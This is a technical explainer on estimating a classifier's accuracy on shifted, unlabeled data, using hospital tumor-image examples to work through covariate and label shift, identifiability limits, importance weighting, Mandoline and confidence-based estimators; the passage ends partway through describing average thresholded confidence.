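# Estimating a model's accuracy on shifted data without labels

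## The problem and the terms needed to state it

Label-free accuracy estimation means predicting a trained classifier's accuracy on new, unlabeled data. A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, and its accuracy is the share of inputs it assigns to the correct class. Developers usually measure accuracy on a test set of labeled examples not used in training. The result holds for later inputs as long as they resemble the test set, but they often don't.

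Suppose a classifier detects tumors in microscope images of tissue. It is right on 90% of the labeled images from hospital A, where its training data came from. Hospital B is considering using it and has thousands of unlabeled images, which come from different patients and show tissue that was stained differently. To help it decide, B wants to estimate the classifier's accuracy on its own images, using only the classifier, A's labeled images and B's unlabeled ones.

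Here A's images are the source data and B's images are the target data. A label-free estimator is any procedure that predicts the target accuracy from labeled source data and unlabeled target inputs.

The drop can be large. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) includes a real example of this case, built from patches of lymph-node tissue collected at five hospitals. Standard classifiers reached 93.2% accuracy on new patches from the hospitals in the training set and 70.3% on patches from a hospital not in the training set, with a standard deviation of 5 to 6 points between training runs.

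Someone at B could label a few hundred images and count the mistakes. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual reason for wanting an alternative, which is that new labels are slow and expensive to collect, especially if the target data keep changing. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem with diagnostic models trained on patients from Beijing and Shanghai and offered to hospitals in Guangzhou.

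The estimate should reflect any drop in accuracy, whatever its cause. Koh and colleagues give the example of models that find wheat heads in photographs of fields. Densely planted wheat is harder to pick apart, so a model may do badly in a new region partly because even a model trained on that region's photographs would have trouble. A researcher studying the effect of the shift has to separate it from this difficulty, but a farmer deciding whether to use the model doesn't need to.

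### How target data can differ from source data

Each example has an input x and a label y. The source data follow a distribution p_S(x, y) and the target data follow p_T(x, y), but we observe only the target inputs, which follow p_T(x).

Under covariate shift, the inputs change in frequency while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. Suppose 80% of A's images come from a new scanner, on which the classifier is 95% accurate, and 20% come from an old one, on which it is 70% accurate, so its overall accuracy at A is 90%. If B uses the two scanners equally often, and the images from each scanner are otherwise like A's, the accuracy at B is 82.5%, which can be calculated without any labels from B. Importance weighting generalizes this calculation by giving each labeled source example the weight p_T(x)/p_S(x), so that the weighted examples represent the target distribution.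 Here, each old-scanner image has a weight of 2.5 and each new-scanner image has a weight of 0.625.

Under label shift, the class frequencies change, but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. For example, B might be a cancer center where 30% of the images show tumors, compared with 10% at A. If the classifier is right on 92% of healthy images and 72% of tumor images, its accuracy is 90% at A and 86% at B. The correction is again to reweight, this time by class, but this requires the share of tumor images at B, which is unknown because B's images are unlabeled. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) is part of a line of work on inferring class frequencies from unlabeled inputs.

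The way labels depend on inputs can also change. If B's pathologists count a borderline growth as a tumor and A's do not, the same image has different correct labels at A and B. Accuracy then changes even though the images do not. Yu and colleagues report that this kind of shift is common in tabular data, probably because tables often leave out variables that affect the outcome, whereas changes in the inputs are the main kind of shift in images and text.

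Most estimators assume that this last kind of change does not occur, as *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes in its overview of the field. Some assumption of this sort is unavoidable because unlabeled target data alone do not determine accuracy, as Garg and colleagues proved.

Real shifts usually combine several kinds of change. Two hospitals can differ in patients, stains and imaging equipment at once. In the lymph-node data, Koh and colleagues used equal numbers of tumor and healthy patches at every stage, so a difference in tumor frequency cannot explain the fall in accuracy to 70.3%. They cite earlier work that points to staining as the main source of variation between hospitals in similar datasets.

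### Confidence, agreement and the scoring of estimates

A classifier usually produces a raw score for each class and turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Its confidence on an input is the highest of these probabilities. If it gives an image 0.97 for "tumor" and 0.03 for "healthy", its prediction is "tumor" and its confidence is 0.97.

Calibration is the property that predictions made with confidence p are right a fraction p of the time. Of 1,000 predictions made with confidence 0.8, a calibrated classifier gets about 800 right. Neural networks often lack the property. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that miscalibration could get worse even while classification error went down, and recommended temperature scaling as a simple remedy. The method divides all raw scores z by a single positive number T before the conversion to probabilities:

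probability of class j = exp(z_j / T) / Σ_i exp(z_i / T)

With raw scores of 4 and 2 for two classes, T = 1 gives a confidence of 0.88 and T = 2 gives 0.73. The predicted class stays the same because dividing the scores by a positive number preserves their order. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) describes the usual way to find T, which is to minimize the negative log-likelihood on labeled source examples. This penalty grows as the probability of the correct label shrinks. Because T is fitted to source data, it is not guaranteed to calibrate the model's confidence on target data.

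Agreement is the share of inputs on which two models give the same prediction, and disagreement is the share on which they differ. Both can be computed without labels. For example, two tumor classifiers that give the same answer on 850 of B's 1,000 images have 85% agreement and 15% disagreement.

Researchers test an estimator on labeled target datasets by hiding the labels from it and comparing its estimates with the true accuracies. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the gap between the two, in percentage points, across target datasets. For example, if the estimates are 80% and 70% and the true accuracies are 84% and 68%, the gaps are 4 and 2 points and the MAE is 3. Some methods return an upper limit on the error rate instead of a best guess. These are measured by coverage, the share of target datasets on which the true error rate is no higher than the limit. Coverage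 means little unless we also know how close the limits are to the true error rates, because a useless limit of 100% error has perfect coverage.

Other papers report only how strongly a score correlates with accuracy. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) defines its goal this way and distinguishes between using a score to follow one model across many datasets and using it to rank many models on one dataset. A score can rank ten models perfectly without indicating whether the best one's accuracy is 90% or 60%. Correlation is therefore not enough for hospital B's decision, and someone still has to convert the score into an accuracy.

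### What the task is not

Outlier detection, also called out-of-distribution detection, aims to flag individual inputs from classes outside the training set, such as a photograph of a coffee cup uploaded by mistake at hospital B. Many detectors use the same confidence values as label-free estimators, but their output labels each image as an outlier or not and doesn't estimate the classifier's accuracy. That accuracy could be 70% at B even with no outliers, because the classifier can be wrong on ordinary tissue.

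Shift detection means determining whether the distribution of inputs has changed at all. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, treat it as a two-sample test of whether a batch of source inputs and a batch of target inputs could have come from the same distribution. Their most effective approach fed both batches through an existing classifier and used a standard statistical test to compare the output probabilities for each class. On average, it detected large shifts more than half the time with only 20 target examples.

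A detectable shift can leave accuracy unchanged, though. Rabanser and colleagues took COIL-100, a collection of images of 100 objects photographed from all sides, and used angles from 0° to 175° as source data and angles from 180° to 355° as target data. Their tests correctly detected the shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not drop. They also found a shift in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits whose training and test sets should match. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centered. A test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the difference did not hurt accuracy.

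Koh and colleagues trained a model to report which of nine kinds of object, such as cars, pedestrians and traffic lights, appear in a photograph of a driving scene. Its accuracy was 87.1% on a mix of daytime and non-daytime photographs and 89.7% on non-daytime photographs alone. Earlier studies had found that darkness made models worse at drawing boxes around objects or tracing their outlines. Koh and colleagues suspect that noticing tail lights at night is easier than drawing a box around the car. The same change in the images can therefore lower accuracy on one task but not on another, and a test that compares only the images cannot distinguish these cases. Such a test also misses the drop in accuracy that occurs when B's pathologists label borderline growths differently, because the inputs show no change.

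Adaptation means changing the model so that it does better on the target data. Garg and colleagues explicitly exclude this from their problem, keeping the classifier fixed and aiming only to know its accuracy. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) covers both estimation and adaptation in one framework but treats estimating performance, explaining its change and improving the model as separate steps. An adapted model's target accuracy is as unknown as the original model's, and an attempt to make a model more robust may not help. On the lymph-node data, Koh and colleagues tried CORAL, a training method from the adaptation literature that penalizes differences between hospitals in the network's internal features. Accuracy at the unseen hospital was 59.5%, against 70.3% with ordinary training. Results varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 7.7 points for CORAL), so the size of the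 loss is uncertain, but nobody would have seen it without labels from that hospital.

### The benchmarks

Most experiments on label-free estimators use image classifiers and a few public benchmarks. Many of the benchmarks derive from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes with a standard validation set of 50,000 images, or from CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes.

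*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard set of corrupted images. It applies 19 synthetic corruptions to the ImageNet validation images at increasing severity (*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, 2024). CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. Corrupted images keep their original labels, so such sets yield dozens of target datasets without any new labeling.

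*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) introduced ImageNetV2, a test set of 10,000 images collected about a decade after the original by the same procedure, along with a new test set for CIFAR-10. Despite the matching procedure, classifiers did not generalize reliably to the new images. Their ranking barely changed, however, and each percentage point of accuracy gained on the old test set came with a gain of more than a point on the new one.

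*BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) tests models on subpopulations absent from the source data. It groups ImageNet classes into broader ones and splits the members of each group between source and target, so a model might learn "dog" from poodles and terriers and then be tested on Dalmatians. The four resulting tasks, Entity-13, Entity-30, Living-17 and Non-living-26, are named for their number of broad classes. Accuracy fell by more than 30% in most cases. Human volunteers sorting the same images lost very little accuracy, which is good evidence that the target images were not just harder.

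WILDS, the source of the lymph-node data, contains ten real-world datasets, including wildlife photographs from different camera traps, satellite images from different years and regions, and program code from different repositories. Another consists of online comments, where the mention of a demographic group can act as a spurious feature, an input property that correlates with the label (here, "toxic") in the source data but may not elsewhere. Koh and colleagues included a dataset only if standard models did substantially worse after the shift, and put several that failed this condition, including the driving scenes, in an appendix. This condition makes sense for a benchmark of robustness, but it biases the evaluation of accuracy estimators, because a method that always predicts a drop will look better on WILDS than it would in a field where many shifts are harmless.

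### A short history

Researchers were judging classifiers on unlabeled data before deep learning. In *Co-Validation* (2004), Madani, Pennock and Flake trained two classifiers on separate halves of the labeled data and used their disagreement on unlabeled inputs to gauge their error. They showed that disagreement gives only a lower bound on error, because two classifiers that make the same mistake do not disagree. The method worked best in active learning, where the training examples are deliberately unlike the data the classifier is later used on.

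Donmez, Lebanon and Balasubramanian (2010) posed the problem with no labels at all in *Unsupervised Supervised Learning I*. They imagined hospitals that publish their classifiers but keep their patients' records private. Their method requires the true class frequencies, which may be well known for a disease. In its simplest form, it also assumes that the classifier has the same error rate on both classes. If 75% of cases are positive and the classifier calls 65% positive, its accuracy must then be 80%. Out of every 100 cases, it correctly calls 60 of the 75 positive cases positive and wrongly calls 5 of the 25 negative cases positive, for a total of 65.

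Work on deep networks under shift grew quickly in 2021, when several groups published estimators within months of one another. Yu and colleagues group the methods by whether they use properties of the model's outputs on the target data, the distance between source and target data, or agreement between models. Later work has refined these signals and looked for more reliable ones. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that under shift, confidence can stop tracking accuracy, and agreement can rise while predictions are consistently wrong. It therefore adds a foundation model, a large model pretrained on broad data, and aligns its predictions with those of the classifier under test. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (October 2026) addresses a case that earlier work had mostly left out, in which the population changes and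 data quality deteriorates at the same time.

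## When unlabeled data determine accuracy and when they cannot

The same unlabeled target data can be consistent with two different accuracies. Suppose a classifier takes as input one yes-or-no finding x for each tissue sample, which is 1 if the cell nuclei look enlarged and 0 if they don't. It predicts a tumor (y = 1) whenever x = 1, so f(x) = x. In the source data, half the samples are tumors, and x = 1 for 90% of the tumors and 30% of the healthy samples. The classifier is therefore right on 90% of tumors and 70% of healthy samples, or 80% overall.

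In the target data, x = 1 for 78% of samples, up from 60% in the source data. Under covariate shift, the probability of a tumor given x is the same in both datasets. In the source data, 75% of samples with x = 1 are tumors and 87.5% of samples with x = 0 are healthy, so the target accuracy is 0.78 × 0.75 + 0.22 × 0.875 = 77.75%.

Under label shift, tumors look as they did before but have become more common. If q is the new share of tumors, then 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.78, which gives q = 0.8. The target accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 86%.

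| | Source | Target, covariate shift | Target, label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples with x = 1 | 60% | 78% | 78% |
| Samples that are tumors | 50% | 61.25% | 80% |
| Tumors among samples with x = 1 | 75% | 75% | 92.3% |
| Healthy among samples with x = 0 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 63.6% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 77.75% | 86% |

The unlabeled data are identical in the two cases, so collecting more of them would not show even whether accuracy rose or fell. A few labels would distinguish the cases. Of 100 target samples with x = 1, about 75 would be tumors under covariate shift and about 92 under label shift.

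### The identifiability result

Garg and colleagues stated this as a general proposition. Suppose we know the source distribution p_S(x, y) and the distribution of target inputs p_T(x) exactly, as if both samples were infinite. For an arbitrary classifier, target accuracy is identifiable (only one value fits what we know) exactly when p_T(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, is identifiable.

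One direction is simple. If only one p_T(y|x) is possible, we can calculate the accuracy of any classifier from it. For the other direction, suppose two labelings p and p′ both fit what we know but differ on some target inputs. Choose a classifier that answers 0 wherever p makes label 1 more likely than p′ does, and 1 wherever p makes it less likely. This classifier makes more errors under p than under p′:

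error under p − error under p′ = ∫ |p(y=1|x) − p′(y=1|x)| p_T(x) dx > 0

The same data are therefore consistent with two different accuracies. In the worked example, a tumor is more likely under label shift than under covariate shift for both values of x, so the classifier in the proof always predicts "healthy". Its accuracy is 20% under label shift and 38.75% under covariate shift.

Therefore, without assumptions about the classifier, no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. A method that is right under covariate shift will generally be wrong under label shift, and vice versa.

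The proof chooses the classifier after the two labelings, so it does not show that every classifier's accuracy is ambiguous. Garg and colleagues give an example with two overlapping normal distributions, one for each class. At least one classifier in this example has the same error under covariate shift and label shift, although they state that the errors differ for every classifier. If a classifier has a higher error under covariate shift, the classifier with the opposite answers has a lower one, and gradually changing one into the other passes through a classifier with equal errors. An estimator for one fixed classifier can therefore succeed without identifying every label if it assumes something about that classifier. It might assume that confidence relates to correctness in the same way on source and target data, or that several classifiers make independent errors.

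Unlabeled data can sometimes rule out an assumption. In the worked example, label shift requires the share of samples with x = 1 to be between 30% and 90%. A share of 95% would imply that 108% of the samples are tumors. But a share of 78% does not confirm label shift, and no share can rule out covariate shift, because both values of x occur in the source data. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the type of shift as generally difficult or impossible to identify from unlabeled data. Its method avoids the problem by using a little supervision from the target distribution.

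### Importance weighting under covariate shift

Under covariate shift, p_T(x, y) = w(x) p_S(x, y), where w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x) is the importance weight. It follows that

target accuracy = E_S[ w(x) · 1{f(x) = y} ]

Here E_S is the average over the source distribution, and 1{f(x) = y} is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. In the worked example, the weights are 0.78/0.60 = 1.3 for x = 1 and 0.22/0.40 = 0.55 for x = 0, which again gives an accuracy of 77.75%.

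The formula requires overlapping support, meaning every input that can occur in the target data can also occur in the source data. If hospital B uses a stain that hospital A never uses, A has no labeled images with that stain to give more weight to, so the weighted average leaves out B's images that use it.

When overlap is thin, the estimate is still right on average but noisy. Suppose one kind of tissue makes up 1% of A's images and 50% of B's. Each of A's images of that tissue gets a weight of 50, so among 1,000 labeled images, about 10 carry half the total weight. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², the 1,000 images give an estimate about as precise as 40 unweighted ones would. A few predictions on those 10 images that happen to be right or wrong can move the estimate by several points.

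The variance of the weights can even be infinite. *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a shift between two normal distributions. If their means are equal, the weights have infinite variance when the target variance is at least twice the source variance. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri) gives guarantees for learning with unbounded weights, but these require the average squared weight to be finite.

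In practice the weights are also unknown. A common way to estimate them is to train a second classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs and use its odds, p(target|x)/p(source|x), rescaled for the sizes of the two samples. With images, this classifier tends to separate the two samples too well for the weights to be useful. If color alone distinguishes the two hospitals, nearly all of A's images get a weight close to zero, even if color has no effect on the tumor classifier's accuracy.

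### Estimating class frequencies under label shift

Under label shift, the classifier's error pattern within each class stays the same, so we can work backward from its predictions to the class frequencies. The confusion matrix records how often the classifier predicts class i when the true class is j. For each predicted class i,

p_T(prediction = i) = Σ_j p_S(prediction = i | y = j) · q_j

The left side comes from the unlabeled target data and the matrix from labeled source data, so the only unknowns in the linear equations are the target class frequencies q_j. The estimated accuracy is the average of the source accuracies on each class, weighted by q_j. This calculation gave the estimates of 80% tumors and 86% accuracy above.

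*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) already called this the standard procedure. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gave error bounds for it and applied it to high-dimensional data such as natural images. The 2018 paper gives the example of a pneumonia predictor that was trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease and flags 5% of patients in January. If the predictor detects half of all cases and wrongly flags 0.05% of healthy patients, the true rate in January is (0.05 − 0.0005)/(0.5 − 0.0005), or about 9.9%, almost double the share it flags.

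The predictor can be inaccurate and badly calibrated, but the method does have requirements besides label shift itself. Every class in the target data must occur in the source data, and the confusion matrix must be invertible. It is not invertible if the classifier cannot distinguish two of the classes at all. Lipton and colleagues' bound on the squared error of the estimated class weights is proportional to

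(1/σ²) · ( ‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m )

where n and m are the numbers of source and target examples, k is the number of classes, w holds the ratios of target to source class frequencies, and σ measures how far the matrix is from being non-invertible. The bound gets worse as the shift grows and as the classifier gets less able to separate the classes. In the worked example, x = 1 for 90% of tumors and 30% of healthy samples, so an error of one point in the target share of x = 1 changes the estimated share of tumors by 1.7 points. If the figures were 55% and 45%, it would change the estimate by 10 points.

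Saerens and colleagues proposed using the classifier's probabilities instead of its predictions. Their method starts from the source class frequencies, adjusts each target example's probabilities to the current frequencies with Bayes' rule, averages the adjusted probabilities to get new frequencies, and repeats until the frequencies stop changing. Each round raises the likelihood of the target data. They tested the method on artificial data, with a network trained on equal classes. When the true share of one class was 10%, their method estimated 14.7% and the confusion matrix 18.1%. At 90%, the estimates were 85.6% and 80.9%. Both methods erred toward the training frequencies. The confusion matrix probably corrected too little because they computed it on the training examples, where a network makes fewer mistakes than on new data. Unlike the confusion matrix, their method needs reasonably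 accurate probabilities.

*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) treats these as the two main families of methods and mentions a variant of the confusion-matrix method that penalizes class weights far from 1.

### Impossibility results in domain adaptation

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010) asked which assumptions make adaptation possible without target labels. Their theorems are about learning a classifier, but their examples also apply to estimating accuracy.

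In one example, the inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. The source data contain only odd-numbered points, all labeled 0, and the target data contain only even-numbered points, all labeled 1. No input occurs in both, so no input's label changes and covariate shift holds. The two sets also look almost the same, since any interval contains nearly equal shares of each. But a classifier that always predicts 0 has 100% accuracy on the source data and 0% on the target data.

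Requiring overlapping support does not solve the problem. Ben-David and colleagues point out that giving the missing points a tiny probability in the source data restores overlap but barely changes the outcome for any realistic sample. With images, the same input almost never occurs twice, so assuming covariate shift alone does little to determine the labels of new inputs. A method must also assume that similar inputs have similar labels. Ben-David and Urner found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

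Ben-David and colleagues proved that covariate shift does not guarantee successful learning, even if the source and target inputs are close in distribution. It also does not guarantee success if one classifier in the family under consideration has a low error on both source and target. In either case, for any learning algorithm and any sample sizes, there is a labeling that meets the conditions and gives the algorithm an error of at least 50% with probability at least one half. Closeness and a jointly good classifier are sufficient together, and divergence-based bounds on target error depend on both. However, nobody can verify without target labels that a jointly good classifier exists.

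They also give a case where importance weighting fails completely. Source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while target inputs all fall in a narrow strip at the top of that range. The source labels in the strip are 1, but the best single-threshold classifier predicts 0 there, because getting the strip right would cause more mistakes elsewhere. Importance weighting counts only the source examples in the strip, so it estimates a target accuracy of 0%. This is correct if the target labels are also 1, but the true accuracy is 100% if they are 0, and the available data are the same in both cases.

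### Are real shifts arbitrary?

These proofs assume the most damaging labeling, which real shifts don't produce. Most of the features that indicate a tumor in an image from hospital A also indicate one at hospital B, so it is reasonable to object that worst-case results have little bearing on practice. Experiments give this objection some support. Garg and colleagues followed their impossibility result with an estimator that, in 2022, was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones across many benchmarks.

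The worked example is realistic. Hospitals routinely differ in their mix of patients and in their tumor rates, and the model's accuracy differs by 8.25 points depending on which difference explains the shift. The theorem shows that no method can get both cases right from the same inputs, or use those inputs to confirm which case applies. A method's good record on past shifts is therefore evidence about similar shifts, and someone has to judge whether the next one is similar.

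So a method must assume some link between the target inputs and their labels, or between the tested classifier's visible behavior and its mistakes. Knowing how the data arise can help in choosing the assumption. Lipton and colleagues associate label shift with predicting causes from effects, such as a disease from its symptoms, and covariate shift with predicting effects from causes. During an epidemic, a cough becomes a stronger sign of pneumonia, but pneumonia causes the same symptoms as before, so label shift is the better assumption. The label shift assumption fails if B's scanner makes every tumor look different.

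When two assumptions are both plausible, it makes sense to calculate the estimate under each. A hospital that needs 75% accuracy could accept the classifier in the worked example under either assumption, but one that needs 80% would have to label some samples.

### Mandoline: reweighting on chosen properties

Chen and colleagues' method, Mandoline, asks users to say what they think has changed. Users write "slicing functions", which are simple yes-or-no rules such as "this image is blurry" or "this sentence contains the word *not*". Mandoline then weights the source examples by how common each combination of answers g(x) is in the target data relative to the source data:

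estimated accuracy = E_S[ (p_T(g(x)) / p_S(g(x))) · 1{f(x) = y} ]

This avoids the problem with color described above. If color differs between hospitals but is unrelated to the labels and the classifier's mistakes, users can leave it out, and the weights stay moderate. But users must include every relevant property that shifts. Chen and colleagues' error bound has one term for relevant shifts that the slices miss, one for errors in correcting noisy slices, and one for limited data, which is the only term that shrinks as the samples grow.

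In the simplest test of Mandoline, the researchers raised the share of blurry face photographs from 1% in the source data to 30% in the target data, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 97.4% to 95.6%. With blurriness as the only slice, Mandoline's mean error was 0.16 points, compared with 0.53 for ordinary importance weighting and 1.74 for assuming no change. This is close to a best case, because the researchers gave Mandoline labels for the same property they had used to create the shift. On a set of online comments where they changed how often various groups were mentioned, ordinary importance weighting did better, with an error of 0.03 points against Mandoline's 0.12.

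A harder test used eight language models from before mid-2021 that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The source dataset, SNLI, has one genre of text, and the target, MNLI, has many. Nobody knew exactly what had changed, so the slices were based on the model's predicted class and its uncertainty. The accuracy estimates were off by 3.6 points on average, compared with 5.5 for ordinary importance weighting and 6.2 for assuming no change. The largest errors were 5.9, 17.9 and 15.6 points, respectively.

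The estimate can depend heavily on the choice of slices. Chen and colleagues also used HANS, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence always reuses words from the first. In SNLI, such overlap almost always means that the second sentence follows from the first, but in HANS it does so only half the time. They moved 1% of HANS into the source data to give it some relevant examples. With a slice for word overlap alone, the estimate's error was 16.9 points. Adding slices for likely non-entailment, sentence structure and model uncertainty reduced it to 5.9 points, and adding a slice based on ordinary importance weights reduced it to 0.6. The researchers used the target labels to measure these errors. A user without those labels would have had five estimates and no direct way to tell which was best.

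### Population changes mixed with data faults

Recorded inputs can also change because of how they are recorded. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* gives the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening falls, subscribers may be listening less, which makes them more likely to leave, or a failed database join may have filled in zeros for subscribers who listen as much as before. The recorded inputs can look the same in both cases.

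The paper compared two estimators that make opposite assumptions about the shift. Importance weighting assumes that the population changed. Optimal transport matches each new record to a similar labeled one and copies its label, which assumes that the records changed but their outcomes did not. Both estimate the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged customers who leave with the share of leavers who are flagged. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

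| Cause of the shift | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less active users | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join in half the records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked when its assumption held and otherwise did worse than assuming no change. When both causes were present, neither method beat that baseline.

The proposed remedy is to collect more information about how the inputs were produced. Data pipelines can log whether a join succeeded or how old a stored value is. With these logs, an engineer can reproduce the fault on labeled reference data, reweight those data using only variables the fault did not affect, and measure the model's performance. On twelve public tabular datasets with missing values added, this combined method estimated accuracy with an average error of 1.70 points, compared with 2.55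 for importance weighting and 3.38 for assuming no change. It was also usually the most accurate method on the other datasets and faults.

These experiments used simulated faults, and the main tests assumed that engineers had identified all of them correctly. When four faults occurred at once and engineers had identified only some, the average error fell with each additional fault identified. Reweighting also captures a population change only as far as the untouched variables reflect it. In a twelve-week simulation of the streaming service, the method missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled. The drop occurred even without the added faults.

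## Reading accuracy off the model's own confidence

The simplest label-free estimators use only a classifier's confidence values on source and target data. They assume that confidence relates to correctness on the target data in some known way, and they do not model how the inputs or the class frequencies changed.

Suppose the tumor classifier gives these confidences on ten of hospital A's labeled images and ten of hospital B's unlabeled ones:

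- Source: .99, .97, .95, .93, .90, .85, .80, .70, .62, .55
- Target: .98, .94, .90, .84, .77, .72, .66, .61, .57, .52

The classifier is right on eight of the ten source images, so its source accuracy is 80%. Ten images are far too few in practice, but they keep the arithmetic short.

### Average confidence

Average confidence (AC) is the mean confidence on the target data, used directly as an estimate of accuracy:

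AC = (1/n) Σ_i max_j f_j(x_i)

Here f_j(x) is the probability the classifier gives to class j, and the sum runs over the n target inputs. The ten target confidences average 75.1%, so AC estimates an accuracy of 75.1%.

This is correct if the classifier is calibrated on the target data, because its average confidence then equals its accuracy. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, proved that under this assumption AC is right on average and converges to the true accuracy as the sample grows. They also derived a confidence interval using the fact that, if predictions are independent, the number of correct ones follows a Poisson binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in trials with different probabilities. For 1,000 target images with the same mix of confidences as in the example, the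 95% interval is about 75.1% ± 2.5 points. The interval accounts only for random variation, so it can be narrow and still miss the true accuracy if the classifier is miscalibrated.

Even pure covariate shift can make a calibrated classifier overconfident. Suppose two thirds of A's images with confidence .8 come from a new scanner, where the classifier is right on 90% of them, and the rest come from an old scanner, where it is right on 60%. Overall it is right on 80%, which matches its confidence. If B's images with confidence .8 come equally from the two scanners, it is right on only 75% of them, even though no image's label has changed. Pampari (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, found that very small covariate shifts can destroy calibration, and *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) still describes the failure as frequent.

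Average confidence (AC) can err in either direction, but it usually overestimates accuracy. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) reports this for ImageNet classifiers on several naturally shifted datasets, including one of hand-drawn sketches.

### Difference of confidences

Guillory and colleagues proposed using the change in average confidence instead of its level. Their difference of confidences (DoC) is the average confidence on source data minus the average confidence on target data. In its simplest form, the method subtracts this difference from the source accuracy:

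DoC estimate = source accuracy − (AC on source − AC on target)

The source confidences average 82.6%, so confidence fell by 7.5 points, and the estimate is 80% − 7.5 = 72.5%.

DoC assumes that the calibration gap is the same on target data as on source data, where the classifier is overconfident by 2.6 points. Whether this improves on AC depends on the true gap on target data. If B's true accuracy is 65%, the classifier is overconfident by 10.1 points there, so AC is wrong by 10.1 points and DoC by 7.5. If B's true accuracy is 76%, the classifier is slightly underconfident, and AC is wrong by 0.9 points and DoC by 3.5.

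DoC beats AC when the target gap is in the same direction as the source gap and more than half as large. This condition is weaker than the one Kivimäki and colleagues state, which is that the gap must grow. If overconfidence shrinks from 2.6 to 2 points, for example, AC is wrong by 2 points and DoC by only 0.6.

Guillory and colleagues also used DoC as the input to a regression that predicts the drop in accuracy, so the predicted drop can be larger or smaller than the drop in confidence. Fitting the regression requires labeled shifted datasets, but these can be artificially corrupted copies of source images. The method also assumes that the relationship between confidence and accuracy under artificial corruption holds under the real shift. Garg and colleagues found that this relationship changed when the target data contained new subpopulations.

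### What temperature scaling can and cannot repair

Temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a number fitted on source data, removes most of the calibration gap on the source. Suppose the example has two classes and the fitted temperature is 1.19. Average source confidence falls from 82.6% to 80.0%, matching the source accuracy, and average target confidence falls from 75.1% to 72.7%. AC and DoC then both estimate 72.7%, because they differ only by the source gap, which is now zero.

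Temperature scaling can have a large effect on AC. In Garg and colleagues' tests with a DenseNet image classifier, it reduced AC's mean absolute error from 24.6 to 8.5 points on corrupted ImageNet images, and from 33.5 to 12.8 points on satellite images from later years and different regions. But Guillory and colleagues found that AC did better without temperature scaling. This may be because temperature scaling raises the confidence of a model that is underconfident on source data, which makes the estimate worse if the model is overconfident on the target data.

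Temperature scaling cannot correct a gap that appears only on the target data. In the scanner example, predictions with confidence .8 are calibrated at A, so they need no adjustment there, but they are overconfident at B. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that accuracy estimates for target data therefore remain too optimistic after calibration on source data.

One response is to give source examples importance weights before fitting the temperature, so that the fit reflects the target mix of inputs. With correct weights, this would solve the scanner problem, at least for the average confidence. But it has the usual difficulties of importance weighting, including the need for overlapping support. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* also objects that these methods use the target data only to calculate weights and still calibrate on source examples.

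Roschewitz (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, measures how far each target input lies from its nearest training examples in the network's internal features. The method counts inputs beyond a certain distance as errors and applies a confidence-based estimator to the rest. This helps keep confident mistakes on unfamiliar inputs from inflating the estimate, but it will underestimate accuracy if the classifier gets many of those inputs right.

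### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues' average thresholded confidence (ATC) does not read confidence as a probability. It uses the source labels to find a cutoff and then counts how many target predictions exceed it:

1. Choose a threshold t so that the share of source examples with a score of at least t equals the source accuracy.
2. Estimate target accuracy as the share of target examples with a score of at least t.

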